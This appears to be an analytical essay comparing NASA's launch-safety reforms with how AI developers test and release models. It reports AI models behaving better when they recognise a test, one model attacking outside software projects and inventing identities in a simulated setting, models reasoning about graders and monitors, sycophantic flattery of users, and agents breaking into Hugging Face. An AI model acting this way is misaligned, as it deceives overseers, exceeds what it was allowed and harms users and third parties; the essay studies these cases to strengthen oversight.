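A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers haven't found the right way to ask for it. To draw out an ability, evaluators try different prompts, give the model better tools, train it further on the subject or let it work for longer. They call this elicitation. OpenAI calls its capability results for Astra a lower bound because more elicitation might have revealed greater capabilities.

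How OpenAI counts refusals can greatly change a model's score on one of its biology tests. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that could matter to someone making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80 percent. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent.

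The model's real knowledge probably lies between the two figures. OpenAI used the higher one, the cautious choice, because a user who bypasses the refusals can get the knowledge behind them. A hurried tester who recorded only the first score would have placed the model on the safe side of the threshold.

For some of its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests. Testers need this version before they can start, so it belongs in the last column of the table.

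### Tasks that take days

OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Even though Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself, it needed 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a test that stopped after a day would have missed it.

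The experts then realised that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Following the spacecraft principle "test as you fly" therefore added 40 percent to the running time. An hour-long test on thousands of computers could not have replaced this one, because each step of the attack depended on what the model had already found.

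Long tasks are also slow to prepare, because METR has to measure or estimate how long each one takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) increased its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's range was still 2.3 times its central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older set of tasks.

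The length of tasks that models can complete was doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, tasks must become eight times as long within a year to remain challenging, so a team that began with eight-hour tasks would need 64-hour ones. This growth is part of the background to the warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

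### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Astra remarked on being tested in 51 percent of Apollo's samples at its highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it did so in 41 percent, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly because of this test recognition and partly because the testing period was short.

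Models don't always write it down when they consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and, in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, found signs that the model was privately considering this.

Running more tests doesn't solve the problem of a model behaving better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of all tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5 percent. A million runs would make that estimate very precise, but it would still be half the true rate.

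Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust. More explicit instructions to stay off the internet reduced this to 2 of 500 runs.

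Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and it was sometimes right. It may have attacked only because it believed that nobody would be hurt, in which case the danger is smaller than the test suggests. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. AISI could not yet tell which explanation applied to Astra and was running further experiments.

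Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In OpenAI's replay of its own staff's coding tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 percent of cases, far fewer than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI left out every task on which either Astra or the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra scored better only because it recognised the test, though a model may recognise a test without showing it. Anthropic has also run audits while suppressing the internal activity linked to recognising a test.

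### When the released version is not the tested one

Tests of an early checkpoint can overstate or understate problems in the final model. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview behaved worse than the final one, so testing them would have overstated its faults. As training went on, Astra reasoned slightly more often about how a grader or monitor would treat its work, though the increase varied between sets of tasks. An early checkpoint would have shown less of this reasoning.

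NASA's remedy for a changed product is to verify it again. Automation makes this much easier for an AI developer than for a spacecraft builder, because the developer can rerun thousands of stored questions on the final model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes using such regression testing to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds did not work on Astra.

Rerunning old tests can show that an old fault has not returned, but it may miss a new kind of fault introduced in the last weeks of training. Slow expert testing is also harder to repeat. If a specialist spends two weeks probing a checkpoint, someone has to decide whether the model has since changed enough to justify another two weeks.

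Tests can also miss faults after a model's release, because developers keep training models that people already use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. The best-documented case of a developer's tests missing a fault involved one of these updates.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

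The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the user ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

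Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the new model with the old one, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Without a test, the managers had to weigh a vague worry against good numbers, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

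The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests override people's judgment. The results were probably accurate, but they measured other things. Users did like the model, and its appeal to them was part of the fault.

OpenAI's account mentions no deadline. Running the same tests for longer would probably have produced more good scores. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what was bothering the testers and written a test for it. Mars Polar Lander similarly had a requirement for the whole spacecraft with no matching test.

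OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Of these measures, the first matters most for testing under pressure, because it lets a tester stop a release based on an impression without first having to quantify it.

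### Testing without a list of requirements

The main difference between the two fields is that spacecraft have written requirements to test against and AI models largely do not. Engineers who run out of time to test a spacecraft can list what they have not verified, as JPL's board later did for Mars Polar Lander. Nobody could write such a list for everything a chatbot might do in conversation with millions of people.

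A developer with a precise test may still not know what score should count as dangerous. In one of OpenAI's new biology tests, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI set the warning threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described the choice as difficult. Astra scored 0.40. This is reassuring if 0.60 is the right threshold, but the experts had no specification to check that number against, as spacecraft engineers do when a specification calls for newtons.

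To include this difference in the model from the start of this section, let *p* be the share of faults that the planned tests could reveal at all. The share that testers find in *t* weeks is then *p*(1 − *e*^(−*t*/8)). If *p* is 90 percent, extending a test from one week to twenty-six raises the share found from 11 to 87 percent. If *p* is 30 percent, the same extension raises it only from 4 to 29 percent. These values are again invented, but they show why more time helps less where no one knows what to test for.

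The difference is one of degree, because spacecraft requirements also have gaps and AI developers have clear questions about some dangers, such as whether a model can break into a hardened browser. Testers can also use time to raise *p* by exploring a model without a script, following up odd results and talking to people who use it. This work has no fixed end or pass mark, so it is easy to cut when a release date approaches.

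### What a correction after release can repair

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Wide use is also a powerful test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 500 times in the first week. No evaluation team could run that many conversations, but the fault may harm the users who encounter it.

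Restoring an old version of a model doesn't undo a decision someone made on bad advice, or take back dangerous information a user has already copied. If the model has broken into another company's computers, that company still has to deal with the damage. A developer that has published a model's weights for download can't recall the copies. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour and can pause a conversation automatically, but the monitor runs at the same time as the model, and OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes.

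Someone must also notice the fault. Anyone who used ChatGPT could see the flattery, but a model that falsifies one research label in several hundred might do so for months before anybody checked. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Until then, people inside and outside the company had been relying on the "very low" estimate.

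## Engineers with authority outside the project, and the right to object

An engineer who finds a gap in the testing can affect the launch only if someone with power over it has to listen. On many projects that person is the manager, who is also responsible for the cost and the schedule. NASA now gives part of the manager's power to engineers outside the project, through a system called technical authority. It made this change only after losing two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts. Engineers had raised concerns before the crew died in both cases.

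### The night before Challenger

NASA moved Challenger's last launch from 22 January 1986 to the 23rd, and then to the 26th, according to Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006) in *Analysis of NASA’s Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*. Bad weather and a faulty hatch handle then delayed it to the 28th. The forecast for that night was unusually cold for Florida, in the twenties Fahrenheit (roughly −7 to −2 °C).

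Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, were worried about the cold. Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to close a gap. On the evening of 27 January the engineers advised NASA's managers by teleconference not to launch below 53 °F (12 °C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

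After that flight, in January 1985, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that this work had low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return. A year later the engineers still had no test results.

NASA's managers pointed out that O-rings had also been damaged on a warm flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His complaint had some merit, because the launch rules contained no 53-degree limit and Thiokol was proposing one the night before launch. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. During the break, its most senior manager there told the head of engineering to take off his engineering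 hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new one, so a colleague in Utah did. NASA's booster managers never told the officials who gave final approval that the engineers had objected, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the launch, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, that his side had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. They could not, because nobody had tested the seals at such low temperatures. The demand reversed the usual burden of proof, and some engineers later complained of the same reversal with Starliner.

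The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented that night, when the discussion covered only flights with damaged O-rings. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged ones, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63 °F or colder, and on only three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. The Commission chose the temperature cutoff after the accident, which makes the pattern look a little cleaner than it was. Still, someone with enough time before the night of the decision could have made the same list without any new tests.

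### How a fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years before publishing *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She argued that competent people who followed the rules came to accept a dangerous fault step by step, a process she named the normalization of deviance. She rejected the view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Engineers repeatedly found damage that the design did not allow, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The shuttle then flew again. The first acceptance mattered most because it changed the standard. The design called for no erosion, but from then on engineers compared new damage with earlier damage, and only worse damage stood out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likened NASA's record of past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched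 to hold each larger departure from the design.

Safe flights also seemed to be stronger evidence of safety than they were. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. A vehicle with a 12 percent chance of disaster on every flight would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the record could not rule out a very high risk. It was even weaker evidence about the safety of launching in colder weather than on any earlier flight.

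The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia board thought this comparison could be made only in hindsight. Someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die, whereas NASA's managers examined one incident at a time and thought each decision was sound. Several normal flights usually followed a bad one, so managers received reassurance along with the warnings.

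Vaughan's theory explains why NASA flew with the fault for years better than it explains the night before the launch. By then, some engineers no longer considered the erosion normal. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing in July 1985 that it could kill people. On 27 January, the engineers recognised the danger, but managers overruled them. An organisation that has come to accept a fault needs outsiders who will compare it with the original requirement, and one that overrules its engineers needs someone who can refuse to proceed. NASA's first reform did not do enough to provide either.

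### Why a safety office did not save Columbia

NASA stopped flying the shuttle for more than two years and, on the Commission's recommendation, created an office of safety, reliability and quality assurance, as Scientific American's *With a Planned Moon Launch, NASA Must Put Safety First* recounts. The next 87 flights returned safely. Then, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up with seven people on board.

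The design did not allow for foam strikes either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10 percent of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had formally classed the earlier cases as in-flight anomalies, but they gave a lower status to one in October 2002, when a large piece hit a booster. They set the deadline for a fix after the following flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. They were trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and other repairs had used up the spare time. NASA had never tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing. After the accident, investigators fired a piece at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

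While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras. Managers turned them down, partly because the request had not come through the right channel and partly because nobody had shown that the pictures were necessary. But the engineers needed the pictures to prove the danger. As with Challenger 17 years earlier, engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

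The safety office could do little about this because it had little independence in practice. Headquarters wrote safety policy but did not control most of the safety staff working on the shuttle. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, so its managers decided how much review of their own programme to fund. The office also lacked the engineers to analyse the foam itself. According to the Board, it could only ratify the risk assessments it received. NASA had made many of the changes recommended in 1986, but later managers undid them as budgets shrank and more of the work moved to contractors.

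The Board therefore recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by NASA Headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements, and it alone could grant waivers, or permissions to depart from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. If such an authority had existed, the managers facing the 2004 deadline could not have downgraded the foam strike by themselves.

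### How technical authority works today

NASA has two chains of command, which meet at the top of the agency. One controls the money, the schedule and the project managers. The other consists of the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, the chief health and medical officer, and the specialists under them at NASA's centres, who work beside the project managers. NASA funds these specialists separately, so a manager who dislikes their advice can't save money by removing them.

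Suppose a valve must work at 60 °C and the project has tested it only to 50 °C. The manager can test it further, change the design or ask for a waiver, but the technical authority responsible for the requirement decides whether to grant the waiver. If the remaining risk concerns safety, the relevant technical authorities must formally agree that it is acceptable. If people could be hurt, those who will take the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent. The manager can accept the risk on the project's behalf only after getting these approvals.

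Under NASA's dissent procedure, anyone on a team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If someone files a dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, and each adds its position and reasons. They then present the dispute to the next level of both chains of command. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator. Such a procedure would have brought Thiokol's objection to the people who approved Challenger's launch.

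The rules favour settling a dispute before anyone acts on the decision. But a manager who thinks it best for the project may "proceed at risk" during the appeal, as long as the next level of both chains knows. This is sensible for most decisions on the ground, because a team can undo the work if the appeal succeeds, but it can't undo a launch. Technical authority is therefore a weaker check than a veto, and the Administrator, who answers to the White House and Congress for the schedule, makes the final decision.

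Engineers who object also need evidence. In 2003 NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and analyses for any of its programmes. Its small permanent staff, based at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, calls on specialists from NASA's other centres, industry and universities. The center can't refuse a waiver, but it can provide test results that don't depend on the project's willingness to pay for them, which the engineers lacked in 1986 and 2003.

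### The record since 2003

The new arrangement had its first public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the tank that NASA had not redesigned. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station and that further delay would create schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery flew safely in July. Griffin's decision still rested partly on the schedule, but he knew who objected and why, unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch in 1986.

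Three years later, people who objected to a shuttle launch won more time. A hydrogen valve on the shuttle Endeavour had broken during a flight in November 2008, and engineers did not yet know what a loose fragment might do to the pipes on Discovery's next mission. NASA postponed that launch by about a month, to March 2009, while teams ran tests and analyses.

All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely, but this is limited evidence that flights had become safer. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a 68 percent chance of 22 safe flights in a row. In *The Next Accident*, an essay published by the Engineering and Safety Center, Chaikin recalls the center's deputy director telling engineers that NASA was setting a new record every day for time without a major accident in human spaceflight. Chaikin is more cautious and writes that "awareness has a shelf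 life". Years without an accident had also reassured NASA before both shuttle losses.

Normalization of deviance also continued after the reform. In July 2013, Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet began filling with water during a spacewalk, and he could have drowned. Water had appeared in the same helmet a week earlier, but the team had blamed a leaking drink bag and let him go out again without a proper investigation. NASA's investigators found that staff had come to regard small amounts of water in helmets as normal, and that some hesitated to report the leak formally because a report would create so much work. Such reluctance limits a technical authority, which can refuse a waiver only if someone requests one.

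Starliner is a harder case for defenders of this arrangement. NASA had technical authorities throughout the capsule's development, but they did not prevent it from flying a crew with thrusters that had run hotter than their qualification limits. In 2024, those who doubted that the capsule was safe did prevail in the decision about whether the crew should return in it, though several of them told investigators how hard it had been to get their concerns heard. Technical authorities also depend on how much of a contractor's work project staff can see, and the Starliner contract limited this.

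Staff who use NASA's reporting channels may still find them frustrating. An opinion article in Scientific American describes a safety engineer who reported a possible launchpad fire risk to a manager in 2015, then to NASA's safety reporting system and its Inspector General. The manager sharply criticized the engineer, who feared retaliation. The reporting system protects anonymity by limiting contact with people who file reports, so the engineer couldn't add context or find out whether anyone was acting. This is one anonymous account and can't show whether the fire risk was real, but staff who get no reply have little reason to use the system again.

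These cases suggest that when engineers have authority outside the project, their objections are more likely to reach the top and someone is more likely to fund a test. This arrangement helps less when nobody recognises a fault as one, or when the head of the organisation also wants to launch.

### Who can stop a release at an AI developer

AI developers have people with some of these powers, but the same executives usually supervise both the release and the safety work. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the chief executive or their appointee makes the decision.

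OpenAI's board can overrule management through its Safety and Security Committee. In 2024 the company gave this committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could require safeguards and halt a release. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation but only observes the board of the business, which gives him some distance from its commercial aims. Soon after the agreement, he told the Associated Press that he couldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. NASA's 2006 dispute is useful evidence because the objections became public. Without similar disclosures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's committee has used its power.

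Anthropic's policy in 2025 required its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the release of a more dangerous class of model, and to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors, so they can change who runs the company, but this is a slow way to stop a particular release. The Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to a technical authority. But Jared Kaplan, who took on the role in 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he shared responsibility for producing the models he was supposed to check.

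Neither policy gave safety staff a separate budget or an appeal procedure as detailed as NASA's. A board committee meets occasionally and mostly sees what others prepare for it, so it is more like the NASA Administrator, who hears the final appeal, than the engineer who works beside the project manager. An evaluator who has five days left but thinks a test needs ten must usually ask for more time from a manager in the same organisation that wants to release the model. An AI developer could copy NASA without any new science by giving named evaluators their own funding and requiring their signature whenever someone shortens a planned test.

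### What protection objectors have

In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. But a company can revise such promises, and employees may have no way to enforce them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this protection into law. It covers employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and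 substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. The monthly updates address the complaint of NASA's launchpad engineer. In court, an employee must first show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

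The gaps matter when testing is shortened. An evaluator who thinks a one-week test is inadequate may have no specific danger to report, because finding one would take the missing weeks. Legal protection also depends on whom the evaluator tells. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained after the OpenAI dismissals that California protects disclosures to government or inside the company, but not to private outside groups or the press. He thought it probably should not protect those outside disclosures (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

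### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they said the reasons they were given did not make sense.

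In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking an article about model designs that were supposedly harder to monitor. They argue the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They maintain that they followed the rules then in place during an unprecedented investigation, when OpenAI was still writing its policies. According to the letter, Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders.

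Korbak, Balesni and Wang each describe a different explanation from OpenAI for their firing. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

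OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told reporters that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader strongly endorsed the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

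According to later reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR. The company suspected that someone had passed model designs to an outside expert, which the three deny. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position has good reason to take leaks seriously, but disappearing messages are a common privacy setting and don't show what anyone shared.

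OpenAI has published no specific findings, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company may have had a legitimate reason to dismiss the employees and still have made their colleagues afraid to talk to evaluators. NASA avoids part of this difficulty because an engineer who takes a problem to the Engineering and Safety Center is still talking to someone within the agency. An AI developer that relies on outside evaluators needs its staff to share confidential information outside the company, and then has to decide which conversations were part of the job. The letter asks OpenAI to write rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its employees.

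The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The agreement with one assessor, Apollo Research, bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

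Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking among other things for a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

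If that report is right, the episode is the closest known AI parallel to the Challenger teleconference, because staff described a gap in the safeguards and managers responded by citing a date. But the report is secondhand, and the executives' account is missing. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours in advance. Better monitoring might therefore have prevented the harm, although engineers who build a monitor after an incident already know what it has to catch.

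### Is AI development drifting the same way?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argue that the process Vaughan described is already under way at AI developers. They compare Challenger with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find four mechanisms. Production pressure turns safety work into an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution. Past success creates false assurance. The division of work keeps warnings from people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

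The evidence for production pressure in AI is good. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set, and the reported answer to the two employees is further evidence. Structural secrecy is harder to establish. If the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in did reach executives, the information got through and somebody with authority decided not to act on it, which is closer to the last night before Challenger than to the years of drift.

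Evidence is mixed on whether safety testing at AI companies gives false assurance. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests before running them. But Anthropic raised its published estimate of catastrophic risk after incidents came to light, and OpenAI paused some training and added new tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face. By contrast, NASA lowered the official status of the foam problem after the October 2002 strike.

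Oversight of AI can hardly have eroded, because there was little to begin with. Barkett and colleagues partly accept this when they call AI governance "embryonic" by historical standards. Their comparison with the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, fits AI developers' self-assessment well, but it describes a weak starting point more than a decline. The shuttle's design specification forbade O-ring erosion, so Vaughan could measure how far NASA had moved from it. AI developers wrote their own standards recently and keep revising them. Barkett and colleagues respond that common practice becomes the standard when no older one exists, which would make drift harder to see.

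The paper acknowledges that it has no "smoking gun", because the full evidence of normalization becomes available only after a disaster. The resignations of safety researchers and the changes to safety policies could also be read more favourably, as signs that companies are learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are harder to inspect than a worn seal. The paper also acknowledges that it mixes companies with governments, and that AI developers know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

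The Columbia accident makes that last concession less reassuring, because knowing about a danger did not help NASA much when its organisation stayed the same. NASA had a detailed public report on Challenger, and many of the staff who kept the shuttle flying despite loose foam must have known its lessons. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, heard "echoes" of the first accident in the second.

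Another weakness is that all three of the paper's cases ended in disaster. The paper uses them because investigators documented them so well, and it acknowledges that such cases can't show how often drift leads to failure. Finding that out would require studying organisations that worked under the same pressure and had no accident.

One proposed way to tell drift from learning before an accident is to check what prompts companies to change their safety policies. Companies that are learning would be expected to change them after new information about safety, while companies that are drifting would loosen them after moves by competitors. Nobody has yet made this comparison systematically, and individual examples support both explanations. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable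 safeguards, which is consistent with drift. The tests it added in 2026 followed an accident, which is consistent with learning.

Their remedies resemble those NASA adopted after 2003. They want safety staff to report to managers who are not responsible for release dates, and to have the power to delay a release without being overruled by people under pressure to ship. They want every safety objection to be answered in writing and sent to a higher level outside the release team. They also recommend requiring new evidence of safety at each stage of a release, so that a model does not advance merely because nobody has proved it dangerous. Most of these measures would be worth having even if the diagnosis of drift is wrong, because a single rushed decision can do the same damage as a slow decline.

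## Verification by people who did not build the system

An engineer with technical authority can refuse a waiver, but usually has to judge the request from tests the project itself ran. For software, NASA also pays a separate organisation to examine the requirements, code and tests of its most important missions. It calls this independent verification and validation (IV&V). Validation means checking that a system meets its users' real needs, which the written requirements may have missed.

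### How NASA checks software twice

The practice grew out of the Challenger accident. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, recommended an independent check of the shuttle's flight software, and NASA hired a contractor to do it. By the early 1990s, NASA was considering ending this work to save money, but another council committee, led by the software safety expert Nancy Leveson, advised against it. In 1993 NASA set up a permanent independent verification and validation (IV&V) facility in Fairmont, West Virginia.

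The engineering standard IEEE 1012 divides independence into three kinds. One of these, technical independence, means that the checkers did not help develop the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem, using their own tools where possible. A programmer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when writing the test.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the checkers' budget, so the project can't save money by ending the analysis.

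NASA requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for its largest and most important projects. It also requires IV&V for projects in the next category down if the mission is in one of the two classes with the lowest tolerance for risk. NASA's chief of safety can add other projects, but a small, cheap mission would normally not undergo IV&V.

NASA funds this work from an agency-wide budget, which was about $39 million a year in the early 2020s. Because the budget must cover many missions, the analysts rank each spacecraft's software by how much damage a failure would do and how likely a mistake is, then start with the highest-ranked. The arrangement isn't completely independent, because the Goddard Space Flight Center manages the facility and also builds spacecraft, and both Goddard and the projects answer to the NASA Administrator.

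The analysts start long before there is code to test. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something goes wrong. They trace each spacecraft requirement down to the software requirements, the code and the tests. Tracing needs no hardware and is designed to find gaps like the missing touchdown-sensor rule in Mars Polar Lander's software requirements.

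Later, the analysts read the riskiest code and search it with automated tools. They also check whether the developer's tests would reveal a violation of each requirement. For some missions, NASA's IV&V staff have built simulators of the spacecraft's computer that can run the actual flight software.

Analysts in NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) program grade each problem by severity and send it to the project, which must respond and track it until both sides close it. The project can fix the problem or argue that the risk is acceptable. The analysts can take a dispute to NASA's safety officials, but they can't stop a launch themselves. IV&V also covers only software, so it could not have settled whether Starliner's thrusters ran too hot.

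### How strong the evidence is

NASA justifies independent verification and validation (IV&V) mainly by counting the problems that IV&V analysts find and estimating the money saved by finding them early. How strongly either figure supports IV&V depends on which of those problems the developer would have found anyway.

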